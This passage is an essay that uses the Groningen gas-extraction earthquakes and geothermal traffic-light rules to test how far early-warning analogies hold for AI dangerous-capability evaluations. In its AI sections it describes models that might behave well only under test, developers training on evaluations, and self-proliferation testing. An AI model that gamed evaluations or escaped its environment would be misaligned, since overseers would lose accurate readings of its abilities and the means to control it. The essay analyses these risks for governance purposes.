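# Natural and human-made hazards: how far early-warning analogies hold for AI

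## What early warning assumes about the hazard

An early-warning system detects a coming harm and alerts people in time for them to act. Governments and scientific bodies run such systems for storms, floods, volcanic eruptions and epidemics. Since 2023, AI researchers have also used the phrase for testing whether AI models have abilities that could cause severe harm. In both cases, people take measurements now to avoid a disaster later. But whereas no one builds a volcano or earns more as an eruption approaches, an AI company builds its models, sells access to them and does much of the testing. When a test comes out badly, the same company is usually the first that has to act.

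A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, whether a volcano, a reactor or an AI model. The *hazard owner* is the body that builds, runs or enlarges a hazard and gains from doing so. The *warned party* is whoever should act on a warning. For a volcano, that means nearby residents and civil authorities, but for a human-made hazard it often includes the hazard owner.

### The four parts of a warning system

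The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) lists four parts in its definition of an *early warning system*. The first is knowledge of the risk, based on systematic data and an assessment of what the hazard could do. The second is monitoring, in which people detect and analyse the hazard and forecast its likely consequences. The third is communication, in which an official source sends warnings to the people who need them, in a form they can use. The fourth is a prepared response. UNDRR adds that a failure in one part, or poor coordination between the parts, can make the whole system fail.

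For example, a town on the flank of a volcano knows which streets are at risk because geologists have mapped the old mudflows and ash beds. An observatory records small earthquakes, escaping gas and swelling ground, which are *precursors*, measurable signs that tend to come before the harmful event. The observatory may also have agreed on a *threshold*, a measured value, fixed in advance, at which some action is due. When the readings reach it, the scientists call the civil authorities, who evacuate people along roads they chose beforehand. Even excellent monitoring can't get people out if a landslide has closed those roads.

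Several organisations usually share the work of early warning. UNDRR's *Early Warnings for All* describes a UN action plan in which different organisations lead the four parts, with UNDRR leading only the first, knowledge of the risk. The definition of early warning does not restrict it to natural hazards. Fraunhofer's *Technological Hazard* page reproduces UNDRR's definition of technological hazards, which includes factory explosions, dam failures, toxic waste and nuclear radiation. The difficulty lies in what people assume about a hazard when they are thinking of a natural one.

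### How the idea came to AI

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set those numbers by *training*, an automatic process that adjusts them using huge amounts of data. Because developers don't program the model's abilities line by line, they find out what it can do largely by trying it. The most capable models at a given time are called *frontier models*, and they are the most likely to have unexpected abilities.

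In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed testing AI models for dangers on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Many of them worked at Google DeepMind, and others at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research groups. They asked for two kinds of test. A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do. An *alignment evaluation* examines what it is inclined to do, particularly whether it would use its abilities to cause harm without being asked. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including breaking into computer systems, deceiving people, helping to build weapons and "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes its local environment and keeps copies of itself or other AI systems running elsewhere.

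Tests of this kind can look simple. Google DeepMind was developing a game called "Make-me-say", in which the model had to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word, which gives some measure of its skill at manipulation. ARC Evals, then the evaluation team of a non-profit research centre, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. ARC Evals was an *outside evaluator*, an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or examines the developer's safety work.

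The paper's procedure starts before a model is trained and continues after its release. Before a large training run, developers study weaker models, either earlier ones or small experimental ones, to try to forecast what the bigger model will do. They repeat the tests at intervals during the run. Before *deployment*, which means making the model available for use, they test again and give external researchers and auditors access. They keep monitoring the model afterwards, because users will find applications that nobody foresaw and developers may later connect it to new tools. Worrying results should lead developers to delay or pause training, change the training method, settle for a weaker model, or restrict or refuse deployment.

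The paper uses the term for those weaker models, which "might provide early warning signs" of what a larger one will be like. The larger claim, that there is an early warning system, appears in the title of a companion post published on Google DeepMind's website on 25 May 2023, Shevlane (2023), *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, but not in the post's text. The analogy therefore began as a headline, and neither text develops it. Shevlane and colleagues' own comparisons are to the safety testing of food, drugs, airliners and cars, and, for the danger of cheating, to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. These all involve a manufacturer, so they may suit AI better than the early-warning analogy does.

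The paper concedes that weaker models are imperfect precursors. Some abilities appear only at larger scale, and others get worse before they get better as models grow, so a smooth curve through small models can mislead about larger ones. A model may also have abilities that its testers have not found, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the ability is absent. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps greatly improved its performance.

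Thresholds are also harder to define for AI. Swelling of the ground can be measured in centimetres, but dangerous capabilities don't always have a practical numerical score, as Shevlane and colleagues accepted. They wanted tests over a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers could follow a model's progress towards a danger threshold. They also urged developers to write policies for conducting the tests and responding to the results. Several companies have since published such policies, known as *safety frameworks*, which set out the capabilities the company tests for, where its thresholds lie and what happens when a model reaches one. A commitment to slow or halt an activity at that point is called a *stop rule*.

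The 2023 scheme covers UNDRR's four parts fairly completely. The list of capabilities and the scenarios behind it provide knowledge of the risk, evaluations do the monitoring, reports to regulators, other developers and the public serve as the warning, and the response is a pause or a restricted release. The scheme differs from early warning for other hazards in who does the monitoring. The developer conducts evaluations throughout and gives access to outsiders, who add their own. Shevlane and colleagues reasoned that people inside the company know the model's design and can examine it more deeply than outsiders can. They also wanted external audits, and thought that a mature system might require an auditor's or regulator's approval before a risky training run, but in 2023 they judged the supply of such auditors under-developed.

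### Five assumptions

A warning plan for a volcano relies on five assumptions that are too obvious to need stating, but each may be false for a human-made hazard.

1. The hazard does not respond to measurement. Magma rises no differently because someone has buried a seismometer in the slope. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave well only in the test, a possibility that Shevlane and colleagues take seriously. More prosaically, a developer may train a model on the test itself, by accident when the questions leak into the training data or on purpose to get through an audit, and the score then loses its value. Even a developer who merely discards the models that fail will, over time, favour training methods whose models pass for whatever reason. Testing can also add to the danger, since techniques for drawing out a harmful ability would serve an attacker equally well, and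 a badly run test of self-proliferation could end in the real thing.

2. The observer gains nothing from the hazard's growth. A larger eruption does not enrich the observatory. An AI company sells capability, and Shevlane and colleagues point out that results on dangerous capabilities often go together with a model's overall capability. The score that alarms the safety staff may therefore be good news for sales. The paper suggests a separate evaluation group inside the company, independent of the teams that build the model and reporting to the organisation's leaders. That shields the testers from their colleagues. It leaves the company's own interest where it was.

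3. The observer decides what to measure and when. Volcanologists may need a permit and a helicopter, but no owner of the eruption can turn them away. Outside evaluators of an unreleased model depend on the developer for access and for time, which is why Shevlane and colleagues raise the idea of a compulsory minimum period for testing before deployment. What these evaluators lack is *independent detection*, measurement by someone who needs neither the owner's permission nor the owner's data. A developer's own staff have far better access, but they work for a party that gains from the growth. AI testing thus tends to secure either a disinterested observer or a well-placed one.

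4. No warned party sets the hazard's rate of growth. The mayor of the town cannot slow the magma. An AI developer chooses the size and date of its next training run, so any forecast of the danger is partly a forecast of what the warned party will decide. Rivals complicate this, because each company controls its own pace and nobody else's. Shevlane and colleagues feared that a company which learned of a competitor's results might rush its own release, in which case the warning would speed up the thing it warned of. Among their remedies is a modest one, that developers avoid promising customers or investors a particular model by a particular date.

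5. The usual response is to move people, because nobody can switch off the source. Evacuation leaves the volcano as it was. With an AI model the order of convenience is reversed: people can hardly move out of the range of software, while the developer can stop training it or withdraw it, at least as long as it controls all the copies. The cost of responding then lands on the owner, who acquires a reason to doubt the warning.

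This list makes volcanoes look simpler than they are, since commercial pressure also affects eruption and epidemic warnings. Some of the analogy's failures make matters worse, because readings are poorer when the hazard reacts to measurement, or when the observer profits from the hazard or cannot get near it. Another failure could help, because a warned party who controls the hazard's growth and can switch it off has a power that no volcanologist has ever had, though that party may not use it.

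### Blocking a hazard upstream

Researchers at Clark University in Massachusetts were studying technological hazards decades before frontier models existed. Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic (1983), in *The nature of technological hazard*, profiled each hazard using physical, biological and social measurements, which went well beyond the conventional definition of risk. Robert Kates later summarised what made a technology extremely hazardous in *Managing Technological Hazards* (1986). Some technologies, such as pesticides, are designed to kill. Asbestos stays potent for a long time and does its harm late. A jumbo jet can fail catastrophically, motor vehicles do harm everywhere and all the time, and acid rain might cause damage on a global scale that nobody had yet measured. One kind of instrument would probably not work for all of these hazards.

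The same group also worked out how such hazards come about. Clark University's *Technological Hazards*, a list of Kates's publications, includes chapters on "causal structure" that he wrote with Christoph Hohenemser and Roger Kasperson in 1982 and 1985. Kasperson and David Pijawka built on this framework in 1985. Their version, as retold in a National Academies study of garbage from ships, is a chain that starts with human needs. These needs give rise to wants, and people choose a technology to satisfy them. An initiating event in the use of that technology releases something harmful. People or other organisms are exposed to it, and some come to harm.

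Somebody can intervene at every link in the chain of events that leads to harm. For example, the plastic rings that hold drink cans together can end up in the sea and trap small animals. Buyers could do without the rings, the manufacturer could choose another material, or a ship's crew could keep its rubbish on board. If the rings still reach the sea, someone could collect them or free the trapped animals. The early interventions are called "upstream" and the late ones "downstream".

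People can act on a volcanic hazard only at the downstream end of the chain, because a volcano meets no human want and involves no choice of technology. Evacuation, which blocks exposure, is about the best anyone can do. With an AI model, people can also act on the upstream links. A company can decline to train it, train a weaker one, or keep it from release. It is harder to say which event counts as the release. Shevlane and colleagues recommended evaluating models even before a company used them internally, for instance as programming assistants, and thought that a poorly managed test could itself let a model loose. A warning that arrives just before the public launch may therefore come after the release it was meant to prevent.

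Kasperson and Pijawka thought technological hazards receive less attention and effort than they deserve, partly because the many ways to intervene make them look more controllable than hurricanes or earthquakes. People therefore expect a technical fix, whatever the social setting or cost. These hazards are also unfamiliar, and people have little experience of coping with them.

Kates called scientists who understand a technology but have no part in developing or producing it "society's best bulwark against technological surprise". Relying on such scientists addresses the worry about observers who gain from a hazard's growth. It does less to solve the problem of access, because a knowledgeable, independent scientist may still have no way of examining an unreleased model.

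### Signs that pile up unheeded

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into accidents and disasters in Britain over eleven years and found that warning signs had often been there for years. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he asked what stops people from obtaining and using advance warnings, in a passage quoted in the essay *Disaster Incubation*. His findings give reason to doubt the common view that technological disasters are more likely than natural ones to come without warning, a view repeated in *Engaging a Chemical Disaster Community*, a study of the chemical disaster at Graniteville.

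The retrospective *Barry Turner* describes Turner's account of the stages by which disasters develop. At first, people in an organisation share beliefs about the hazards around them and take precautions to match. During the *incubation period* that follows, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but nobody notices or understands them. A precipitating event then exposes the gap in the defences, and the disaster follows immediately. After the rescue, people revise their beliefs.

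Turner gave several reasons why people failed to notice a disaster developing during its long middle stage. They held rigid beliefs, or a decoy problem absorbed everyone's attention while a bigger one grew. Organisations dismissed complaints from outsiders, lost information in complicated situations, and let rules go out of date or be ignored. People were also reluctant to fear the worst, and played down a danger even as things began to go wrong. None of this requires greed or bad faith, and Turner warned against judging decision-makers harshly in hindsight.

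That makes Turner's theory a partial guide to hazard owners. He used "incubation" only for cases where people miss or misread the signs. If an incident's only cause was a wrong response to a *recognised* warning, he thought it was more likely to be an ordinary accident. An owner who reads the sign correctly and carries on because stopping is expensive therefore falls outside the core of the theory. Turner came closer to that case when he wrote about power. He observed that powerful groups can "specify the kinds of hazard that they recognize" and decide which precautions are necessary, sometimes against others who see the situation differently. An owner with that much influence can prevent anyone from taking a reading in the first place.

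In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a substantial minority of accidents in risky systems arise when small failures interact in ways that nobody could have expected. Better attention to precursors would not catch many of these. It does sometimes work. At a National Academies event on accident precursors, the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell described cases in which people ignored the signs and catastrophe followed, and others in which they recognised the signs and may have averted one. It is hard to establish whether they did. Perrow complained that accident investigations look only at systems that failed, and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. Readers of inquiry reports therefore cannot tell how often similar signs accumulate without an accident, and an owner who sees such signs can always hope that they are harmless.

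## Groningen: earthquakes caused and studied by the gas producer

Groningen, a province in the north of the Netherlands, lies above one of the world's largest gas fields. Geologists found the gas near the village of Slochteren in 1959, and the Nederlandse Aardolie Maatschappij (NAM), owned jointly by Shell and ExxonMobil, began extracting it in 1963. The extraction eventually caused earthquakes. NAM was a hazard owner in the full sense, because it increased the hazard by extracting gas to sell and was also, for several decades, the main authority on how dangerous it was.

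In *Groningers before Gas*, the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen (2023) reconstructed the history from some 631,500 digital documents and 69 public hearings. Its seven members all sat in the Dutch parliament, and their report is a political judgment as well as a history. They also criticized parliament, which in their view had recognized the problem late and achieved little.

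### How extraction shakes the ground

The gas fills the pores of a sandstone layer about three kilometres down, and its pressure helps carry the weight of the rock above. As NAM removed gas, the pressure fell and the sandstone had to carry more of that weight, so it compacted and the land above sank. The layer is also full of old fractures, called faults. Where the rock on one side of a fault compacted more than the rock on the other, stress built up until the two sides slipped, causing an earthquake.

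Gas extraction takes a long time to cause earthquakes. Companies have exploited more than 190 gas fields in the Netherlands, and about 15 per cent of these fields have produced earthquakes. Wassing, Osinga and colleagues observe that the earthquakes begin only after the pressure in a field has dropped considerably. They attribute this to the faults not being close to slipping at the outset, so extraction first has to use up a margin of safety. Groningen had about twenty quiet years, but people could infer very little from them about the years that followed.

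After that, the hazard grew with output. Muntendam-Bos and de Waal (2013), in *Reassessment of the probability of higher magnitude earthquakes*, report that NAM extracted 20 billion cubic metres in 2000 and around 50 billion in 2011. Earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more rose from an average of four a year between 1991 and 2002 to 28 in 2011. When annual output rose or fell, the number of earthquakes did the same about a year later.

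The earthquakes were more severe than their Richter magnitudes suggested, because magnitude reflects the energy released at the source. Natural earthquakes mostly start 10 to 100 kilometres down and spread that energy widely, but these started at about three kilometres, under soft clay and peat that can amplify the shaking. A magnitude 3.6 earthquake at the village of Huizinge in 2012 shook the ground as hard as a magnitude 5.8 earthquake had at Roermond, in the south of the country, in 1992. Ground acceleration in both was a tenth of the acceleration of gravity. For a long time nobody had a network of instruments in Groningen to measure acceleration at the surface, so people discussed the danger in terms of magnitude.

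### From "fairy tale" to accepted fact

On Boxing Day 1986 an earthquake shook the area around Assen, south of Groningen, where natural earthquakes do not occur. Meent van der Sluis, a geographer who lived in the town, told newspapers that extracting gas from the Slochteren field had caused it. A NAM spokesman declined to respond to such "nonsense" and dismissed it as "a fairy tale".

Like NAM, the Royal Netherlands Meteorological Institute (KNMI), which records the country's earthquakes, denied that they were connected to gas extraction. In 1990 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in a study meant to check NAM's subsidence figures, judged it very unlikely that gas extraction would cause an earthquake. It put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more at under 10 per cent over the next fifty years. The first of that size in the Groningen field came thirteen years later. Hans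 Roest, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, thought in 1990 that Van der Sluis had argued badly but reached the right conclusion.

Members of parliament kept asking questions, and a supervisory committee studied the matter and reported in 1993 that gas extraction and earthquakes were connected. NAM and KNMI then acknowledged the connection. Both sat on the committee, along with the geological survey and the mining regulator, State Supervision of Mines. The committee expected earthquakes of at most magnitude 3.3, causing only slight damage. NAM was legally liable for the damage but could easily pay for it out of its revenue, so acknowledging the connection cost it little.

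The argument now moved from whether extraction caused earthquakes to how strong they could become. KNMI raised its estimate of the maximum magnitude to 3.8 in 1998 and to 3.9 in 2004. The 2004 figure came from a probability distribution that gave an 84 per cent chance that the strongest possible earthquake would not exceed 3.9, leaving roughly a one-in-six chance that it would. NAM, its shareholders and the researchers nevertheless treated 3.9 as a physical limit. A former NAM director told the Committee of Inquiry that he had read it as "a solid upper limit", and the committee could not understand why KNMI, which saw how its number was being used, had never corrected them. A magnitude 3.5 earthquake in 2006 brought more than 400 damage claims but little reaction outside the province.

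### The operator's monopoly of knowledge

Dutch mining regulations from the 1960s required the operator of a gas field to study the effects of its own activities, or to have others study them, and the Mining Act of 2003 renewed this duty. The rule seems sensible, because the company knows the ground and ought to pay for the research. Shevlane and colleagues made a similar argument about AI developers.

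In Groningen the duty gave NAM what the Committee of Inquiry calls a monopoly of knowledge in its tenth and last conclusion. NAM seldom asked outsiders to check the assumptions in its models, and for a long time nobody else examined them. In the 1970s it studied how far the land would sink, but the public learned the results only after a member of parliament asked about them. When the 2003 act required oil companies to set out the possible harm from mining and how to avoid it, they tried to do as little as possible.

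KNMI, the geological survey, the regulator, Delft University of Technology and the research organisation TNO worked on the field alongside NAM. These few bodies co-operated closely, often on commission from the ministry or the oil companies, and largely set the research agenda. They concentrated on extraction and neglected what the shaking would do to people and houses. Outsiders struggled to be heard. Peter van der Gaag, a geologist, told the committee that the sector treated anyone working alone or in a small firm as a know-it-all or told them to mind their own business. Large research programmes on the effects of mining began only in 2017, more than fifty years after the first gas, and NAM helped to pay for one of them.

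NAM also helped measure the harm. Until the end of 2016, householders had to show that an earthquake, rather than age or soft soil, had cracked their walls. NAM could reject a claim even when the Platform of Independent Geologists, a group of dissenting academics formed in 1993, had assessed the damage as typical of earthquakes. NAM and its shareholders were prepared to spend more on refuting a claim than the claim was worth. Many residents didn't know they could claim, or thought it pointless. The low number of claims in the early decades was therefore poor evidence that there was little damage.

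In a heading, the committee writes that the parties "deliberately" kept knowledge limited. The evidence in its conclusions better supports a lesser charge, that a closed circle of experts had little reason to look for bad news and few people to make them look. KNMI made the same mistakes as NAM even though it had no gas to sell. Much of this resembles the incubation period that Barry Turner described, in which people hold rigid beliefs and dismiss complaints. His account fits Groningen fairly well until the autumn of 2012, when people inside the system interpreted the signs correctly.

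### A state with a share in the gas

The Dutch state was poorly placed to act as a check on the gas producer because it was a business partner with a financial interest in the gas. In 1963 it joined Shell and ExxonMobil in a set of agreements known as the *Gasgebouw*, or gas structure, under which they jointly ran the extraction and sale of the gas. *Interests of the people of Groningen structurally ignored during gas extraction* (2023), a Dutch House of Representatives press release on the inquiry, reports that the national treasury received 363 billion euro, while Shell and ExxonMobil made 66 billion in profits. The state therefore received more than five times as much as the two companies.

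The partners' one written aim was to get as much value as possible from the gas. They kept the terms secret, partly because the oil companies feared that other countries would demand as large a share. The 1963 agreement became public only in 2018, after a Groningen resident found it in the National Archives. Dutch governments came to depend on the gas revenue. In 1981, the politicians forming a new government made room in the budget by selling an extra 4 billion cubic metres of gas, and in 1985 gas revenue reached about 5 per cent of the national economy.

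The Ministry of Economic Affairs was responsible for the gas revenue, the gas supply and the safety of the people living above the field. Its civil servants also sat on the bodies that ran the partnership. Until 2017, NAM helped write the minister's answers to parliamentary questions. The regulator, State Supervision of Mines, came under the same ministry, whose top civil servant assessed the performance of the regulator's head. When the regulator needed a new head in 2014, an oil industry representative attended the candidate's interview. The ministry had given the regulator power to stop extraction at the small gas fields for pressing safety reasons. It excluded Groningen because the country relied too heavily on that field, so the regulator could only advise on extraction there.

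By the definition used here, the state was a hazard owner. It was also a warned party, since only the minister could impose a lower cap on output over NAM's objections. Anyone warning about Groningen therefore had to persuade a ministry that would lose revenue if it acted.

### What the regulator found in public data

The Huizinge earthquake of August 2012 was the strongest the field had produced. People ran out of their houses, and more than 2,000 damage claims followed. Muntendam-Bos and de Waal, of State Supervision of Mines, had already noticed that earthquakes of magnitude 3 and above were coming more often than anyone had predicted. There had been none before 2003 and about one every sixteen months since then.

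The analysis used only public data, from KNMI's online list of earthquakes. KNMI's instruments had picked up every earthquake of magnitude 1.5 or more in the field since 1996, so in this sense Groningen had independent detection for sixteen years before anyone made proper use of it. The delay was partly statistical, because the number of earthquakes began to climb clearly only around 2003 and firm conclusions needed more earthquakes than the early record contained. The Committee of Inquiry thought that the 2006 earthquake could have prompted the same analysis, but the regulator then had nobody with the expertise to do it.

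Earlier estimates of the maximum magnitude had pooled earthquakes from all the Dutch gas fields, but the two scientists looked at Groningen alone. Simulations showed that the Groningen record was not enough to determine the maximum, except that it lay above the 3.6 already observed.

They could still estimate how often stronger earthquakes would occur. In Groningen, as in most places, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each whole step in magnitude. The regulator expected about twenty of magnitude 1.5 or more in the next twelve months. Magnitude 3.9 is 2.4 steps higher, and ten to the power 2.4 is about 250, so the expected number of magnitude 3.9 or more was 20/250, or 0.08. With an assumed maximum magnitude of 6.0, the probability of at least one within the year was 7.6 per cent. It was 7 per cent with a maximum of 5.0, 5.8 per cent with 4.5, and zero with 3.9. The reassurance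 everyone had relied on therefore came entirely from the assumed maximum.

The report also estimated that halving production would roughly halve the number of earthquakes after a few years, but would still leave a chance of a few per cent of an earthquake of magnitude 4.5 or more within four years. To minimise the risk, NAM would have to cut extraction to about 12 billion cubic metres a year, less than a quarter of its output at the time. KNMI reviewed the work and agreed that earthquakes were increasing and that nobody could rule out magnitudes above 3.9. But it called the model linking output to future earthquakes speculative and wanted more testing.

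### The record year of 2013

In January 2013 State Supervision of Mines advised the minister, Henk Kamp, to cut production as far and as fast as realistically possible. The advice surprised few people in the partnership, because the regulator had been discussing its results with NAM since September. Dutch News' *Oil firms tried to influence government on Groningen gas* describes confidential minutes, obtained by the newspaper NRC, which record attempts by members of the partnership to soften the recommendations. They complained that the regulator had drawn far-reaching conclusions too quickly. By mid-January the oil companies accepted that earthquakes might be ten times as strong as they had thought, but argued that the evidence did not support a cut.

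Kamp ordered fourteen studies but did not restrict production. His civil servants had not told him that output would rise in 2013 unless he intervened. In November 2012, GasTerra, the company that sold the gas, had told the ministry that other gas, treated to match Groningen's, could replace 20 billion cubic metres a year, and that about 27 billion from the field would be enough to secure the supply. The civil servants had not passed this on to Kamp either. He later told the Committee of Inquiry that knowing this would not have changed his decision.

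The minister set a maximum for production over several years, but from 2010 GasTerra made it a sales target, with bonuses for getting close. To sell more, it persuaded power stations to switch to Groningen gas and mixed Groningen gas into other gas. Unlike the stop rules for injection wells, which oblige the operator to reduce or stop pumping after tremors of a certain size, the limit was a quantity of gas that no earthquake lowered.

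In May 2013, after a cold spring, GasTerra saw that the year's production would be unusually high and warned the ministry that this might look bad. GasTerra could still have sold less, but civil servants replied in June that it should carry on. "This only shows that NL needs Groningen very much," one wrote. NAM extracted 53.8 billion cubic metres that year, the most since 1981. GasTerra's supervisory board, on which the government had a representative, rated the company's sales performance ten out of ten.

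Jan de Jong, who headed the regulator at the time, later called this "a ruthless decision" in an interview that NL Times reported in *Dutch told to slash gas extraction by half to stop earthquakes* (2018). He said people could have died. Prime Minister Mark Rutte told the committee that he had realized how extraordinary the 2013 figure was only after an interview with De Jong in 2018.

In 2014 Kamp proposed capping production at 40 billion cubic metres. The finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, wrote to him of "an enormous loss for the budget", and they settled on 42.5 billion. According to Brookings' *Shaken, not stirred*, this only returned production to the level the government had set before the record year. When a mild winter then reduced demand, Kamp stressed to GasTerra that the budget relied on the expected revenue, and the partners looked for customers so that they could reach the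 new maximum.

### Cold houses and uncertain science

NAM and the ministry had a serious argument for continuing production. Groningen gas contains less energy per cubic metre than most other gas, and boilers and cookers in the Netherlands and parts of Germany, Belgium and France are built to burn it. Suppliers can substitute other gas only after adding nitrogen. If NAM cut production too far, homes, hospitals and care homes might run short in a cold week, which would also endanger lives. NAM told the broadcaster NOS that in 2013 it had concentrated on having enough gas for the winter.

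The Committee of Inquiry called this argument a smokescreen. It found that the partners presented the necessary level of production as fixed when policy could change it, though it did not deny the danger. GasTerra's figure of 27 billion cubic metres was available before the record year began, but nobody pursued it. The figure was open to question because GasTerra was a sales company and the ministry had not asked the transport company, which was responsible for getting the right gas to the right users. The later production cuts did not lead to serious shortages, and in an emergency the government could have disconnected large industrial users before any household.

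The companies also had a motive for keeping the required level high. A 2015 Shell memorandum described lower production as an "anchorless quagmire" because, if producing less gas was safer, producing none would be safest. NAM's shareholders lobbied against a nitrogen plant that would have made more substitute gas, fearing that some of the Groningen gas would then stay in the ground. In 2016 the finance ministry decided against the plant, which would have cost 500 million euros.

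The regulator could not check any of this, because only GasTerra and the transport company had the information. Harry van der Meijden, who led the regulator after De Jong, said he had preferred not to know the minimum, in case it influenced his advice on safety. He later noticed that each time he recommended a cut, the supply turned out to be enough.

The other defence was scientific ignorance. The committee accepted it for the early years, because few fields were so large or lay under so many people, and experts knew little about earthquakes caused by extraction. But it criticised the parties for failing for decades to reduce that ignorance. By 2013 the defence had narrowed to the claim that the case for cutting production was still too uncertain to act on. KNMI's doubts about the regulator's model give that claim some support, but they did not extend to the rising number of earthquakes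 or the lack of a known upper limit on their size. Uncertainty about how bad the next earthquake might be is also a poor reason to increase output. The ministry's only civil servant with a background in geology had similarly argued in September 2012 that uncertainty did not justify delay.

### Courts, prosecutors and the end of extraction

The regulator's analysis made the strength of future earthquakes a public issue, but gas production continued. Residents' groups and local authorities took the government to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. The court first set a lower production level than the minister's in a provisional ruling, then ruled for them in November 2015. In 2017 it overturned a decision to allow production of 21.6 billion cubic metres a year for five years, because the minister had not properly justified accepting that level without assessing the risks.

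The oil companies responded more to the threat of criminal prosecution. In 2017 campaigners won a court order requiring prosecutors to investigate whether NAM was criminally liable. Shell and ExxonMobil then asked the state to decide how much gas to extract and to legally require NAM to extract it, so that responsibility would pass to the government. The Dutch House of Representatives describes the forced investigation as "the real tipping point", after which the parent companies were willing to accept large reductions in extraction.

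Stopping extraction had also become cheaper for the state. Its gas revenue fell from €15.3 billion in 2013 to €3.2 billion in 2017, partly because production was already lower. The economy had recovered, and some ministers hoped that ending extraction would save money because fewer houses would need strengthening. It is hard to tell how much the law would have achieved if the field had still been as profitable as in 2013.

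On 8 January 2018 an earthquake of magnitude 3.4 struck the village of Zeerijp. A protocol already in place gave NAM 48 hours to propose measures after such an earthquake. The ministry told NAM that its proposals did not have to be concrete, although the regulator had asked for concrete measures. E&P reported in *Groningen needs substantial production cut* that NAM proposed halting production at six points and reducing total production, and that the regulator considered this too vague. The regulator added that its advice would not consider gas supply, because balancing supply and safety was the minister's job.

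On 1 February 2018, State Supervision of Mines recommended a maximum of 12 billion cubic metres a year, the same amount its scientists had calculated five years earlier. In *Gas production needs to be reduced significantly* (2018), it admitted that it could not predict which earthquakes would occur at which level of production, and gave that as a reason for caution. This time the minister, Eric Wiebes, promised to follow the advice as quickly as possible, according to Fox Business' *Dutch watchdog urges slash to gas extraction to limit quakes*. His government soon decided to end extraction by 2030, and brought the date forward after another earthquake of magnitude 3.4 in 2019. From 2022 it allowed extraction only in extremely cold winters. Critics found this restriction hard to understand once Russia had invaded Ukraine and gas was scarce, but the government persisted and the field has since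 closed.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

Closing the wells did not stop the earthquakes, because differences in pressure remain underground. Another earthquake, of magnitude 3.4, struck Zeerijp on 14 November 2025. Deutschlandfunk's *Wenn Erdgasförderung Erdbeben auslöst* reports that it damaged more than 2,100 houses. By the summer of 2025 the authorities had counted over 490,000 cases of damage, up from 267,000 at the end of 2022. More than 3,300 houses had been demolished. Researchers estimate that long-term stress may cause 5 to 17 premature deaths a year. NAM now says a stronger earthquake is still possible, as OOG TV reported in *NAM maakte vorig jaar 400 miljoen winst* (2026).

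The threat of prosecution ended without a trial in 2025, when an appeal court found no grounds to prosecute NAM for deliberately endangering residents. By then, the threat had already influenced the companies. NAM has also settled a case with residents over non-material harm, such as distress.

Shell and ExxonMobil are still in dispute with the Dutch state over the costs. The 1963 agreements did not cover how the partnership should end. The two companies, with NAM, brought four arbitration cases against the Netherlands between 2022 and 2024, and in December 2025 Shell began another under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investors. *Shell shock for Dutch climate policy*, an article in The Ecologist sympathetic to campaigners against such claims, reports that Shell wants full compensation for the closure and for the way the costs were divided. In June 2026 a court in Groningen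 ruled that NAM does not for now have to contribute to the state's compensation for owners of unsold homes that have lost value, as NL Times reported in *Court orders new decision on compensation from oil company* (2026).

NAM made a net profit of 420 million euro in 2025 and paid its shareholders 1.43 billion. *Shell en ExxonMobil plunderen NAM-kas waaruit compensatie moet komen voor slachtoffers aardbevingsschade*, an article on the opinion site Joop based on reporting in the financial press, says that the payment takes NAM's equity below the 25 per cent floor agreed with the government to protect compensation for victims. If so, taxpayers may have to cover compensation that NAM can no longer afford.

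NAM still extracts gas from smaller fields, where the regulator has more power than it had at Groningen. In July 2025 the company temporarily closed one of them, Ameland-Oost, because it disagreed with State Supervision of Mines about how far the land may sink.

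## Basel and Pohang: stop rules run by the operator

For most of the Groningen gas field's life, no rule automatically required production cuts after an earthquake. Engineers who drill for geothermal heat usually do work under a stop rule, and AI companies are aiming for the same thing when they write thresholds into their safety frameworks. Operators ran such rules in Basel, Switzerland, and Pohang, South Korea, but in both cities the largest earthquake came after they had stopped pumping.

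### The traffic-light rule

Rock a few kilometres down is hot enough to generate power, but in most places water can't flow through it. To build an *enhanced geothermal system*, engineers drill a well, leave the rock at the bottom exposed and pump in water at high pressure, which opens existing cracks or makes new ones. The geophysicist William Ellsworth explains in Stanford's *Lessons from Pohang* that the aim is to connect two wells through these cracks, so that the operator can send cold water down one and draw hot water from the other.

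Each round of high-pressure pumping, or *stimulation*, causes earthquakes, mostly too small for anyone to feel. Some are welcome because they show that the rock is cracking. The danger is that the water reaches a fault already under strain. The surrounding rock presses the two sides of the fault together, and water pressure inside the fault counteracts that force until the sides can slip.

Operators use a *traffic-light* rule to keep the earthquakes small. Seismometers near the well record the shaking, and staff convert each recording into a magnitude. While the magnitudes stay below the lowest threshold, the light is green and pumping continues. At amber, the operator pumps more gently. At red, the operator stops pumping, at least for a time, and usually opens the well to let some water flow back out. Some schemes add a fourth colour, or a second trigger based on how fast the ground moves.

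### Basel, 2006

Basel stands on an active fault, and an earthquake in 1356 destroyed most of the city. The geothermal project had a four-level traffic-light system, but nobody had thoroughly assessed the seismic risk before pumping began. The project set its own red threshold at magnitude 2.9 or ground movement of 5 millimetres a second.

Pumping at Basel began on 2 December 2006. At 03:06 on 8 December an earthquake of magnitude 2.6 set off the yellow alert, the second level, and about an hour later the operator cut the injection rate. More earthquakes above magnitude 2 followed. The operator declared an orange alert, stopped pumping at 11:34 and closed the well, which kept the water under pressure. An earthquake of magnitude 2.7 came at 15:46 and one of magnitude 3.4 at 16:48. The latter was well above the red threshold, so the operator released the pressure as soon as it could.

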